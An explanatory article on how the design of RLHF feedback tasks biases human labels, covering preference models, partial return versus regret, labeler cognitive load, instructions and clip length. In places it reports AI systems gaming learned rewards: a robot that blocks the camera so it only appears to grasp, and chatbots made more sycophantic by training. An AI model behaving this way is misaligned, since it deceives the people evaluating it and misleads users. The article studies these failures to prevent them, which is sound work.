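# How the design of feedback tasks biases human labels in reinforcement learning, and how to prevent it

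## What a feedback label is and how the task can bias it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system tries things out and a reward function, a formula written by a programmer, scores the results. This works for a game that has a score, but nobody knows how to write the formula for "clean the table" or "give a helpful answer". RLHF replaces the formula with a model trained to predict human judgments. Developers have used RLHF for simulated robots, video games and image generators, and it played a large part in turning language models into useful chatbots.

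The people who judge behavior are called labelers, and each judgment is a label. A label is one person's answer to one question about what was on the screen, not a direct measurement of how good the behavior was. The answer may change with the camera angle, the length of the video or the wording of the question, even if the behavior stays the same. When a feature of the task pushes many labelers toward the same mistake, the labels have task-induced bias, and hiring more labelers for the same task does not remove it.

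### The training loop

The usual reference point is the work of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. One of their tasks was to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. The loop goes like this:

1. The robot acts, at first more or less at random. Each attempt leaves behind a trajectory, meaning the full sequence of situations and actions.
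2. Software cuts short segments out of the trajectories and shows a labeler two of them as video clips. The labeler picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or declines to compare them (in which case the software throws the pair away).
3. A neural network called the reward model trains on all the labels so far. Its input is a situation and an action, its output is a number, and training adjusts it until the clips that people preferred tend to get the higher totals.
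4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the robot's behavior so as to raise the predicted reward. The new behavior yields new trajectories, and these supply the next clips.

All of this happens at the same time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching a robot to backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Across the project, labelers gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. The reward model scores the rest by extrapolating from those labels, so a labeling mistake affects scores well beyond the clips people saw.

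The loop is much the same for a chatbot. The labeler reads two responses to one prompt, the reward model scores whole responses, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained chatbot close to the version they started with.

### From choices to rewards

Labels are choices and rewards are numbers, so something has to connect them. That something is a preference model: an assumed rule by which a labeler's view of what is good turns into a choice. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which is still the standard one. Write $R_1$ for the sum of the rewards inside segment 1 and $R_2$ for the same sum in segment 2. Then

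$$P(\text{labeler prefers segment 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two segments' partial returns, where a partial return is the sum of the rewards in a segment. Suppose segment 1 has three steps worth 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, for a total of 2, and segment 2 has steps worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0, for a total of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the labeler picks segment 1. With equal totals the chance is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%. There is a separate dispute about whether a label reflects partial return or regret, which is how far the decisions in a segment fell short of the best possible ones.

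Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the gap in reward from the labelers' preferences. If 73% of labelers prefer segment 1, the best-fitting gap is about 1. If 80% prefer the worse segment, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ in favor of that segment.

The formula does not guard against this. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it assumes the labeler perceives the value of each option plus a random disturbance, then picks whichever looks larger. The disturbance follows the same distribution for both options, so it favors neither. Christiano and colleagues added one correction for human error, a 10% chance that the labeler answers uniformly at random, because people sometimes slip even when the right answer is obvious. This caps the predicted preference at 95% and keeps a few slips from distorting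 the fit, but it does not correct errors that labelers share.

### Random error and task-induced bias

Suppose labelers compare clips of a warehouse robot carrying a box. In ordinary pairs, everything that matters is visible, and each labeler independently picks the better clip 80% of the time. Give every pair to five labelers and take the majority vote. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are right, which happens with probability

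$$0.8^5 + 5(0.8^4)(0.2) + 10(0.8^3)(0.2^2) \approx 0.94$$

So five mediocre labelers make one rather good one. This is random error, and paying for more labels cures it.

Now suppose that in some pairs, one robot cuts a corner at speed and hits a shelf just after the clip ends. The fast robot looks better in the clip, so even careful labelers each pick it 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the majority is now wrong about 94% of the time. Adding labelers makes this worse, and with nine the majority would be wrong 98% of the time.

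Agreement between labelers, the usual quality check, also fails to detect this bias. Two labelers who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), and so do two labelers who are each wrong 80% of the time. High agreement can therefore mean that labelers are judging correctly or that the same information is misleading them all. To tell which, a designer needs an audit with pairs whose right answer is already known.

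Labelers don't have to influence one another for any of this to happen; in the example they judge independently throughout. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put the point in general form. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from conditions that shift the chance of a given choice by $\delta$, the average label shifts by $f\delta$, however many labels there are. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47, and the fitted reward gap moves from 0 to about 0.12. Correlation between labelers is an additional problem. In their example, 1,000 labelers who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, supply about as much information as 48 independent ones. That makes every estimate shakier without changing the size of the bias. (These numbers are illustrations. The paper is a hypothesis about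 stressed or distressed labelers, and nobody has measured the correlation in RLHF work. The algebra applies equally well to a badly placed camera.)

A badly placed camera can mislead labelers. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that labelers could judge depth. More labelers with the same camera view would presumably have approved the same false grasp.

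### Why training amplifies the error

Training produced that pose, which no one had asked for, because the reward model scored it highly. The last step in the loop searches only for whatever scores highly.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which training makes a behavior more common. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but its main theorem applies to any measurable behavior. In the idealized case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's learned reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. A behavior becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$ across the responses the model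 produces before this training.

Suppose the warehouse robot cuts the corner and crashes in 10% of its runs before training, and the biased labels give those runs a reward 1.39 higher than the rest. The formula then gives a fourfold increase in the odds of crashing at $\beta = 1$, so the robot crashes in 31% of runs. It crashes in 64% of runs at $\beta = 2$ and 88% at $\beta = 3$. The labels are equally wrong in all three cases, so the crash rate rises with $\beta$ only because the optimization is stronger.

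Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction on public reward models. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with the models. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreement earned the higher average reward. They then had a chatbot write several answers per prompt and kept the one with the top score. Choosing from more candidates made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Optimization therefore doesn't always amplify bad behavior. It also strengthens whatever the labels got right, and it has little effect on a bad behavior that the starting system hardly ever shows.

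Answer length is the best-known example in chatbots. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the labels. In two large datasets, an AI annotator that follows a longer-is-better principle matches 57–58% of the human labels, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of this preference may reflect what people actually like rather than a bias introduced by the task, but optimization treats both the same way.

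Collecting new labels throughout training can correct some errors, but not those the labeler can't see. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training on the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which led to endless volleys. Later labels can correct this kind of error, which arises because the reward model extrapolates badly, since a person can see the odd behavior. But if every new clip also stops before the crash, labelers still won't see it and will make the same mistake again.

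### Cognitive load and the shortcuts it causes

The labelers in the crash example couldn't have known better. Often, though, the evidence is on the screen and the labeler doesn't use it because that takes too much effort. The mental effort a task demands is called cognitive load. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. After doing a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance (how well they think they did), effort and frustration.

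*Processing and analysis of portable EEG data for cognitive load assessment* describes the scoring for the full version, in which each rating runs from 0 to 100. For each of the 15 pairs of scales, the person also picks the one that mattered more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the final score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives the "raw" index. For labeling, mental demand and effort are the most relevant scales, while physical demand is of little use for measuring the workload of watching videos.

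The index records how hard a task felt, and people differ in how they perceive and report that. It also doesn't measure accuracy. Watching a clip that hides a crash is easy and would get a low score, even though the resulting label may be wrong.

Load tempts people to put less effort into their answers. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer that will pass instead of working out the best one. Labelers can satisfice in several ways, some more harmful than others.

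Skimming is the easiest to observe. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared pairs of chatbot responses in which all the text was blurred until they moved the mouse over it. They disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses. If everyone skipped at random, the misses would tend to average out. Because they skip the same part, most labelers never see an error in the last paragraph.

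Another shortcut is to judge by one noticeable feature, such as length or confidence of tone. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that labelers of chatbot answers favor assertiveness over factual accuracy. Accuracy is hard to check without outside help. This is probably the worst shortcut for training, because the reward model can learn to reward the same feature everywhere.

Answering at random does less harm because it weakens a preference without reversing it. If a tenth of answers are coin flips, an 80% preference shows up as 77%. Always clicking the left-hand option takes just as little effort and can do much more harm, unless the designer shuffles the positions, which turns the habit into random error.

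The design of a task can determine which shortcut takes the least effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants who had to flag and correct wrong figures accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. The task was data entry, not reward learning, but the mechanism carries over easily. When one answer takes more effort than the other, people make more errors in favor of the easier one.

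### The choices a task designer makes

Designers often settle these matters by habit. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, complains that alignment research tends to treat the interface as an implementation detail, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes interface design as more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how subtle changes affect users. Roughly in the order in which they come up, the choices are these:

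1. The question. If "which is better?" makes labelers judge the outcome while the reward model assumes that they judged the decisions, correct answers turn into wrong rewards.
2. The length of each segment. A clip can end before the consequences of an action arrive, or run so long that people stop paying attention.
3. What the labeler can see. A hidden object or a flattering camera angle makes failure look like success.
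4. How many behaviors appear together, and in what order. A mediocre attempt looks good right after a terrible one, and an option may gain simply from coming first.
5. The form of the answer. Without a "can't tell" button, a guess goes into the data as though it were a preference.
6. Which comparisons to ask for. Some selection methods seek out the pairs whose answers are least predictable, and these are often the pairs that people find hardest to tell apart.
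7. What help to give with long texts and long runs by AI agents. A summary or a highlight saves effort, but it also steers every labeler past whatever it leaves out.

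## Deciding what question the labeler answers

A labeler who reads "which is better?" can compare what happened in the two clips, or how well the agent chose its actions. These comparisons can give different answers when a clip ends before the task does. For example, a delivery van that picks up coins while driving away from its destination gains something during the clip, but driving that way is a bad decision. Labelers settle on one interpretation, usually without noticing, and the developer then fits a reward model assuming they all chose a particular one.

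### Three ways to score a segment

Most developers assume that labelers compare partial returns. For a segment of $n$ steps with rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{n-1}$,

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

This leaves out everything that happens after the segment ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that labelers judge by regret instead. Regret needs two more quantities. $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best possible behavior would collect, on average, from situation $s$ onward. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same total if the robot first takes action $a$ and behaves perfectly afterwards. The difference is what the action threw away, and regret adds up these losses:

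$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

A segment with no mistakes has a regret of zero. There is also a measure in between, the change in expected return, which asks how much better or worse the robot's prospects became:

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

In one example, a van starts 6 moves from its goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, each coin gives +1 and then disappears, and reaching the goal gives +50. Driving straight to the goal earns a total reward of $50 - 6 = 44$. In segment A, the van makes three moves away from the goal and collects three coins. In segment B, it makes three moves toward the goal and collects none.

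| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $-3 + 3 = 0$ | $-3$ |
| Moves left to the goal | 9 | 3 |
| Best total still available | 41 | 47 |
| Change in expected return | $0 + 41 - 44 = -3$ | $-3 + 47 - 44 = 0$ |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

The logistic formula predicts that a labeler picks A with probability 0.95 if we use the partial returns, but B with probability 0.95 if we use the regrets (with the sign flipped, since less regret is better).

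Nothing in this world is random, so the change in expected return here is just regret with a minus sign. The two differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs \$2 and has one chance in 1,000 of paying \$1,000, so buying it loses \$1 on average. The regret of buying is 1 whether or not the ticket wins, but the change in expected return is +998 if it wins and −2 if it loses. Regret therefore measures only the quality of the decision, while change in expected return also reflects how things turned out, including expected future reward.

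### When labelers and the algorithm use different scores

Suppose labelers judge the van by regret, and 95% of them pick B. The developer assumes partial return and fits a reward model with one value for a move and one for a coin. Both segments have three moves, so the moves cancel, and the three coins in A must account for all of the gap of 3 in B's favor. The fitted value of a coin is therefore −1, although its true value is +1. A van trained on this reward will choose an empty road over an equally short one with coins.

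The opposite mismatch is also harmful. Suppose labelers judge by partial return and 95% pick A, but the developer assumes they judge by regret. If the penalty for a move and the value of the goal are already known, the fit has to make A the better decision by 3, which it does by setting the value of a coin to 3. The detour then appears worthwhile, so the trained van drives away from its goal to collect the coins first and earns a true total of 41 instead of 44.

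No labeler made a mistake in either case. They all gave sensible answers to the question as they understood it.

### Which score people use

Knox and colleagues used a game about driving a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid to test this on people. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them the rewards as dollar amounts: \$50 for reaching the destination, a \$50 loss for hitting a sheep, and small gains or costs for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. Coins stay in place in this game, and at best cancel the cost of a move. The workers drove the van for a while, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

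Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted individual choices well. Cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives higher probability to the choices people made, was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50–50. These losses mean that regret gave a typical choice a probability of about 57%, and partial return gave it about 54%.

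A second test is more convincing to my eye than the losses alone would be, since it isolates the part that partial return ignores.

Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's prospects more (the rank correlation was at least 0.3).

The choice of formula also affected how well the van learned to drive. With small training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did. These training sets drew on a second batch of pairs that the researchers had collected purely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, partial return led to worse driving than choosing moves at random. The regret model also did better overall in tests with simulated labelers at several segment lengths. However, it requires more computation,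 because the best possible future has to be estimated again whenever the estimated rewards change.

There is a separate argument for having people report regret, whatever they do naturally. Suppose the van can take a safe road worth 0, or a gamble with even odds of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking because it gains half a point on average, but if the prize were 9, it would lose half a point on average. A labeler who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning above the safe road and the safe road above losing in both cases, so no number of these labels can show whether to gamble. A labeler who always picks the lower regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe road when it is 9.

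Adding a constant to the reward for every step also doesn't change labels based on partial return when the two segments are equally long, because both returns rise by the same amount. But it can change the best plan. If the constant is 2, a move whose reward was -1 now has a reward of 1, and the best plan is to drive around forever without reaching the goal.

This makes it surprising that RLHF works as well as it does, since nearly everyone fits partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) offers an explanation. The coin got a value of −1 above because that reward model had to give every coin the same value. A neural network can give the same move different values in different places. If people choose by regret, the network approximates the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is 0 for the best action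 and negative for every other. In the example, each step of B gets 0 and each step of A gets −1.

A van that maximizes these values as if they were the true rewards still drives well. The best action always earns 0, so the highest possible total from anywhere is 0, and the only way to get it is to take the best action every time. Knox and colleagues prove that the set of optimal behaviors is the same as under the true rewards. The proof assumes exact values, but learned values have errors. If the estimates around some loop add up to slightly more than 0, the van can keep increasing its total by circling forever. The values are also specific to one map. If the goal moves to the other side, A's steps become good ones, whereas the reward for a coin is still 1.

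The distinction mostly disappears when labelers compare single chatbot answers, because both answers start from the same prompt and nothing comes afterwards. It matters when labelers judge one turn of a longer conversation or one stretch of an agent's run.

### Changing people's answers to fit the algorithm

A developer can try to get people to follow an existing formula instead of looking for one that fits them better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026). They taught every participant the rewards, so the experiments changed only how people turned those rewards into choices.

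The table gives the share of labels that matched the target score, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence. "Significant" refers to their main test, which measured whether the labels became more probable under the target formula.

| What changed | Target | People (influenced / control) | Matching labels | Significant? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
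| Score on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes | Better |
| Score on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes | Poor |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No | Better |
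| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | No | Better |
| Question only, random game | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | No | Better |
| Question only, random game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | No | Mixed |

**Displaying the score.** Everyone in this experiment answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" One group saw each segment's partial return, another saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost", and the control group saw only the paths. The first two groups used the numbers without being told to, which shows that displayed numbers can strongly influence people's answers. The method isn't practical, because a developer who could compute the numbers would already have the reward function and wouldn't need labels.

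In the training experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate a score, walked them through an example, and gave them practice pairs with feedback. They also warned them against using the rival score. The partial-return group then answered "which path has the highest score so far?" and the regret group answered "which path has the highest biggest possible final score". (Both segments started in the same place, so comparing final scores was enough.) The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Because training and wording changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Training also roughly doubled the length of the session.

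People in the partial-return group followed the rule well, but the reward learned from their labels often led to poor driving. This is probably because labels comparing segments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to the reward at each step. Segments of unequal length can, because the constant is counted more times in the longer one, but the random pairs in this experiment included too few useful examples. Results improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial pairs in which one van reached the goal early. Even when people follow the assumed formula, the learned reward can be poor if the comparisons lack the information needed to infer it.

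People learned a score in the delivery game, then learned the rules of a space game with different rewards and did their labeling there. This is closer to real work, where nobody knows the reward function of the task that matters. The partial-return training carried over to the space game, but the regret training didn't.

The researchers suspect that the regret task overloaded people. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The regret group also rated their own skill at working out the score lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. But they agreed with their rule more often (6.6 compared with 4.8), so objections to the rule were probably not the problem. In the single-game experiment, focus and self-rated skill did not differ significantly between the groups.

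That is consistent with the overload account but doesn't confirm it. The ratings come from ten people per group, nobody used the NASA-TLX, and 2.4 out of 7 is still fairly easy. The control group's labels already matched regret 73% of the time without training, which left less room for improvement. The learned reward improved even though the labels had not moved measurably toward regret, and nobody has explained why. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge decisions by intuition instead of arithmetic, but they didn't test this.

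**Changing only the question.** The three wordings were:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret)

Asking people about immediate outcomes moved their labels toward partial return, while asking about decision-making made no significant difference, perhaps because people were already judging decisions. The learned reward improved with both questions.

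In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that luck mattered. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to elicit preferences based on change in expected return. The question didn't shift answers significantly toward that target, but it did shift them significantly toward regret, so a designer can't tell what a wording will do just by reading it.

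### How far to trust these results

The significance tests treat every label as independent, but each person in the smaller experiments gave about 50. If we assume that one person's answers have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the correction that reduced 1,000 grouped labelers to an effective 48 also reduces about 440 labels to an effective 75. The ten-point shift from asking about immediate outcomes would then be only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The 22-point shift from partial-return training would still be about 3 standard errors.

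Exclusions are another weakness. The researchers dropped 33 of 60 people from the wording experiment for poor comprehension or inattention. In the training experiment, they dropped 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. After such uneven losses, random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable.

In the game, the labelers knew the exact value of everything, and most segments were three moves long. Someone watching a robot fold laundry has no exact values to go by, and may find it much harder to say what the best next move would have been. The wording effects may be larger or smaller in tasks like that, but these experiments didn't test this.

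Still, as in the 2022 study, the control groups' answers to a neutral question look more like regret than partial return. A developer may therefore do better to change the algorithm than to try to change how labelers answer. One option is contrastive preference learning, which starts from the regret formula and trains behavior directly, without estimating the best possible future at every step. If the algorithm has to assume partial return, a question about immediate outcomes is easy enough to try in a pilot.

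### What labelers believe about the robot

Regret compares each decision with what a perfect driver would do, but the robot may never become that good. Suppose taking a cliff road saves 5 points and going over the edge loses 100. On average, the road gains 4 points for a driver who goes over 1% of the time and loses 5 for one who goes over 10% of the time. Two labelers can watch the same clip, want the same things, and still disagree about the decision because they have different expectations of how well the robot will drive.

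*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the perfect driver in the formula with the driver that the labeler imagines. The paper then simulates a mismatch between the imagined and real driver on a small grid with a goal near two cliff squares. When the agent had perfect control, labels that assumed perfect control led to an average return of 7.9, against 3.5 for labels that assumed random moves half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, labels that assumed perfect control did worse, with an average return of −8.5 against −7.4. With 10% random moves, labels that assumed perfect control still did best, so the match doesn't have to be exact.

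An experiment tested whether real people's beliefs matter. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. Each group had 46 people after exclusions.

Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving did ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small: in a random pair with one person from each group, the crash viewer was about 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis averaged each person's answers first, which avoids treating each label as if it came from a different person, but it used only answers given with extreme confidence. A crash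 video may also make people more careful in general, whatever they think of this particular car.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers about known limits, such as an unusually wide turning circle, and showing them the system's current behavior between rounds of labeling. According to the paper's own theory, though, labelers should have in mind the best behavior that training can achieve, and clips from early in training could make them too pessimistic about it.

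Labelers' answers also depend on what they think the answers will be used for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. The same person may answer "Which drive do you prefer?" and "Which drive should the car learn from?" differently.

### Instructions, practice and pay

Even a well-chosen question contains words that people interpret differently. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) measured how much it helps to explain what such words mean. They had 307 people sort 100 photographs of building entrances by whether the entrance was barrier-free. The participants classified single images rather than comparing behaviors, but vague words cause the same problem in both tasks.

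One group got a vague standard that an entrance had to be "accessible for wheelchair users without help by another person". Another got rules that prohibited steps, allowed a doorstep or curb of up to 2 cm, and required ramps to have a handrail. A third group got incomplete rules, which allowed a "small" doorstep and didn't mention handrails. Half of the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct.

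Accuracy was 85.6% with the full rules, 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 74.9% with the standard. The incomplete rules took about as long to apply as the full ones but barely improved accuracy over the standard. Most of the benefit of the full rules came on entrances with barriers, where accuracy rose from 60% to 76%. People with the full rules also reported trouble with fewer images, an average of 14 compared with 18, so the longer instructions seem to have made the task easier.

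The bonus raised overall accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1% and made people 27% slower, whereas the rules raised accuracy by about 11 points over the standard and took 15% more time. The bonus had a significant effect only among people who had the full rules, who reached 86.7%. This is plausible because a bonus can make people check more carefully but doesn't help them know that a missing handrail counts. People became faster and more accurate with practice, but the gain in accuracy came mainly from barrier-free entrances, so practice did little to reduce the mistakes that the rules reduced most.

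The researchers made the answer key with the same rules they gave the first group, so some of the 11 points reflect agreement with the researchers' definition rather than better judgment. For example, someone with the vague standard who accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail was marked wrong, although a wheelchair user might have managed the ramp.

Designers often want labelers to agree with the definition. "Choose the more helpful answer" leaves each labeler to decide whether a factual error matters more than a missing detail, and a rule can settle that in advance. But if the rule is wrong, careful labelers will all make the same mistake. With the vaguer wording, some of them would disagree, which would give the designer a reason to look at the case again.

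## Choosing how long each clip should be

Knox and colleagues use a pair of driving clips to show how partial return and regret can disagree. In one, a car speeds toward a brick wall, and the clip ends just before it hits. In the other, a car on course for the same wall swerves and ends up with only a scrape. The scrape is the only penalty within either clip, so the car about to crash has the higher partial return, even though the car that swerved ranks higher by regret. If the first clip ran a second longer, it would include the crash, and the car that swerved would rank higher by both measures.

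Longer clips show more of the consequences of the agent's actions and more of the situation in which it acted. They also take longer to watch, are harder to remember, and make it less clear which moment led to the label. A labeler may prefer one 60-second drive to another solely because of a single lane change, but the label applies to the entire drive. It raises the predicted reward of every step in the preferred clip by the same amount, including steps where nothing happened. It takes many labels, on clips with and without the lane change, to identify which steps mattered.

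### When a short clip is enough

A clip that stops before the crash doesn't have to harm training. Software cuts clips from all over a trajectory, so another clip may contain the crash. If labelers judge only what they see, the crash gets a low reward, and the reinforcement learning algorithm learns that speeding toward walls leads to a crash. Christiano and colleagues' instructions fit this approach. They told labelers to judge only the events they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. If a game character was already dead when the clip began, labelers were to count that as average play.

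For this to work, enough clips have to show the crash. Suppose it lasts half a second, somewhere in the middle of a 30-second attempt. A randomly placed 1.5-second clip contains the whole crash about 3.5% of the time, and an 8-second clip about 34% of the time. Labelers also have to judge only what they saw. The delivery-game experiments suggest that people who are asked a neutral question also judge the van's prospects, which they may have to guess from a clip of a second or two.

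Even when labelers follow the instruction perfectly, clips that are too short can hide which plan is better. Suppose a robot can give up, for a penalty of 10, or finish its job in two steps. If each step has a penalty of 4, finishing is better (8 against 10). If each step has a penalty of 6, giving up is better (10 against 12). A labeler who sees one step at a time and always picks the smaller penalty prefers a step of work to giving up in both cases, so the labels don't reveal which plan is better. Two-step clips would fix this, but the same problem returns with a three-step job whose penalty is 3 or 4 a step. Knox and colleagues show how to construct such a task for any fixed clip length. Their proof assumes that labelers make no random errors. If labelers do make random errors, of the kind the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the share who prefer each option gives some information about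 how far apart the penalties are.

### Where the two-second clip comes from

Some earlier systems had people compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues instead used clips of 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari video games. Labelers took 3 to 5 seconds to compare an average pair. The project collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier systems, using less than ten times as much human time.

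The researchers also tried single frames instead of clips, though only on the robot tasks and with simulated labels. Frames did much worse, and getting the same results would have taken significantly more comparisons. They also found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, so a two-second clip would help more than one one-second clip but less than two.

Labelers need a moment to work out what they are looking at before they can judge a clip, and with short clips this took up much of the time. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to pick the shortest length at which the growth was linear, because cutting clips further saves little time and loses information.

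This rule is sensible for saving time, but it doesn't account for accuracy. The 2017 paper doesn't report the timings behind the rule or the error rates at different clip lengths.

Longer clips also helped in games where points are rare. Two short clips often both contained no reward, so the simulated labeler marked them as a tie. Using clips instead of single frames kept such ties from becoming a large majority of the data.

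The game Qbert may show what happens when clips are too short. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colors. After 5,500 queries to people, the system still couldn't beat the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert were confusing and hard to evaluate. With simulated labels, the system eventually did about as well as one trained on the real score. So the clips seem to have contained enough information for a program with access to the reward, but perhaps not enough for a person trying to follow the game. This is still a guess, because the researchers didn't report trying longer clips on Qbert, and the human labels also arrived unevenly and came from people who didn't always agree.

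Labelers can get some of the missing context from outside the clip. Before labeling clips from an Atari game, the contractors had to play the game for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about.

### Tests with simulated labelers

Knox and colleagues varied the segment length from 1 to 20 steps in 30 random versions of the delivery game. A program, rather than people, labeled pairs of random segments by partial return or by regret, and the researchers used the matching formula to learn a reward from the labels. They repeated this with seven dataset sizes, from 3 to 3,000 pairs, and checked whether longer segments led to near-optimal driving in more of the games.

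| Labels follow | Random errors in labels | Average rank correlation of length with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | No | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Partial return | Yes | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Regret | No | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret | Yes | 0.47 | 0.016 |

With seven data sizes, 0.016 is the lowest p-value this test can produce, so the correlation was positive at every size. Longer clips clearly helped partial return when the labels had no random errors, and helped it somewhat when they did. For regret, the effect was too small to see in the plots, which makes sense because regret already takes the future into account. At 20 steps, with no random errors, partial return did about as well as regret and sometimes slightly better.

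This test doesn't show that people should judge long clips, because its simulated labeler added up 20 steps as accurately as one. It covers the difficulty of working out which step earned the label, but not the ways length affects human judgment, such as boredom or forgetting the beginning. The segments that Knox and colleagues showed to people were all three steps long.

### How people sum up what they watched

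People don't judge an experience by adding up its moments. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had participants hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial, and for 60 seconds plus another 30 while the water warmed slightly in another. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more total pain.

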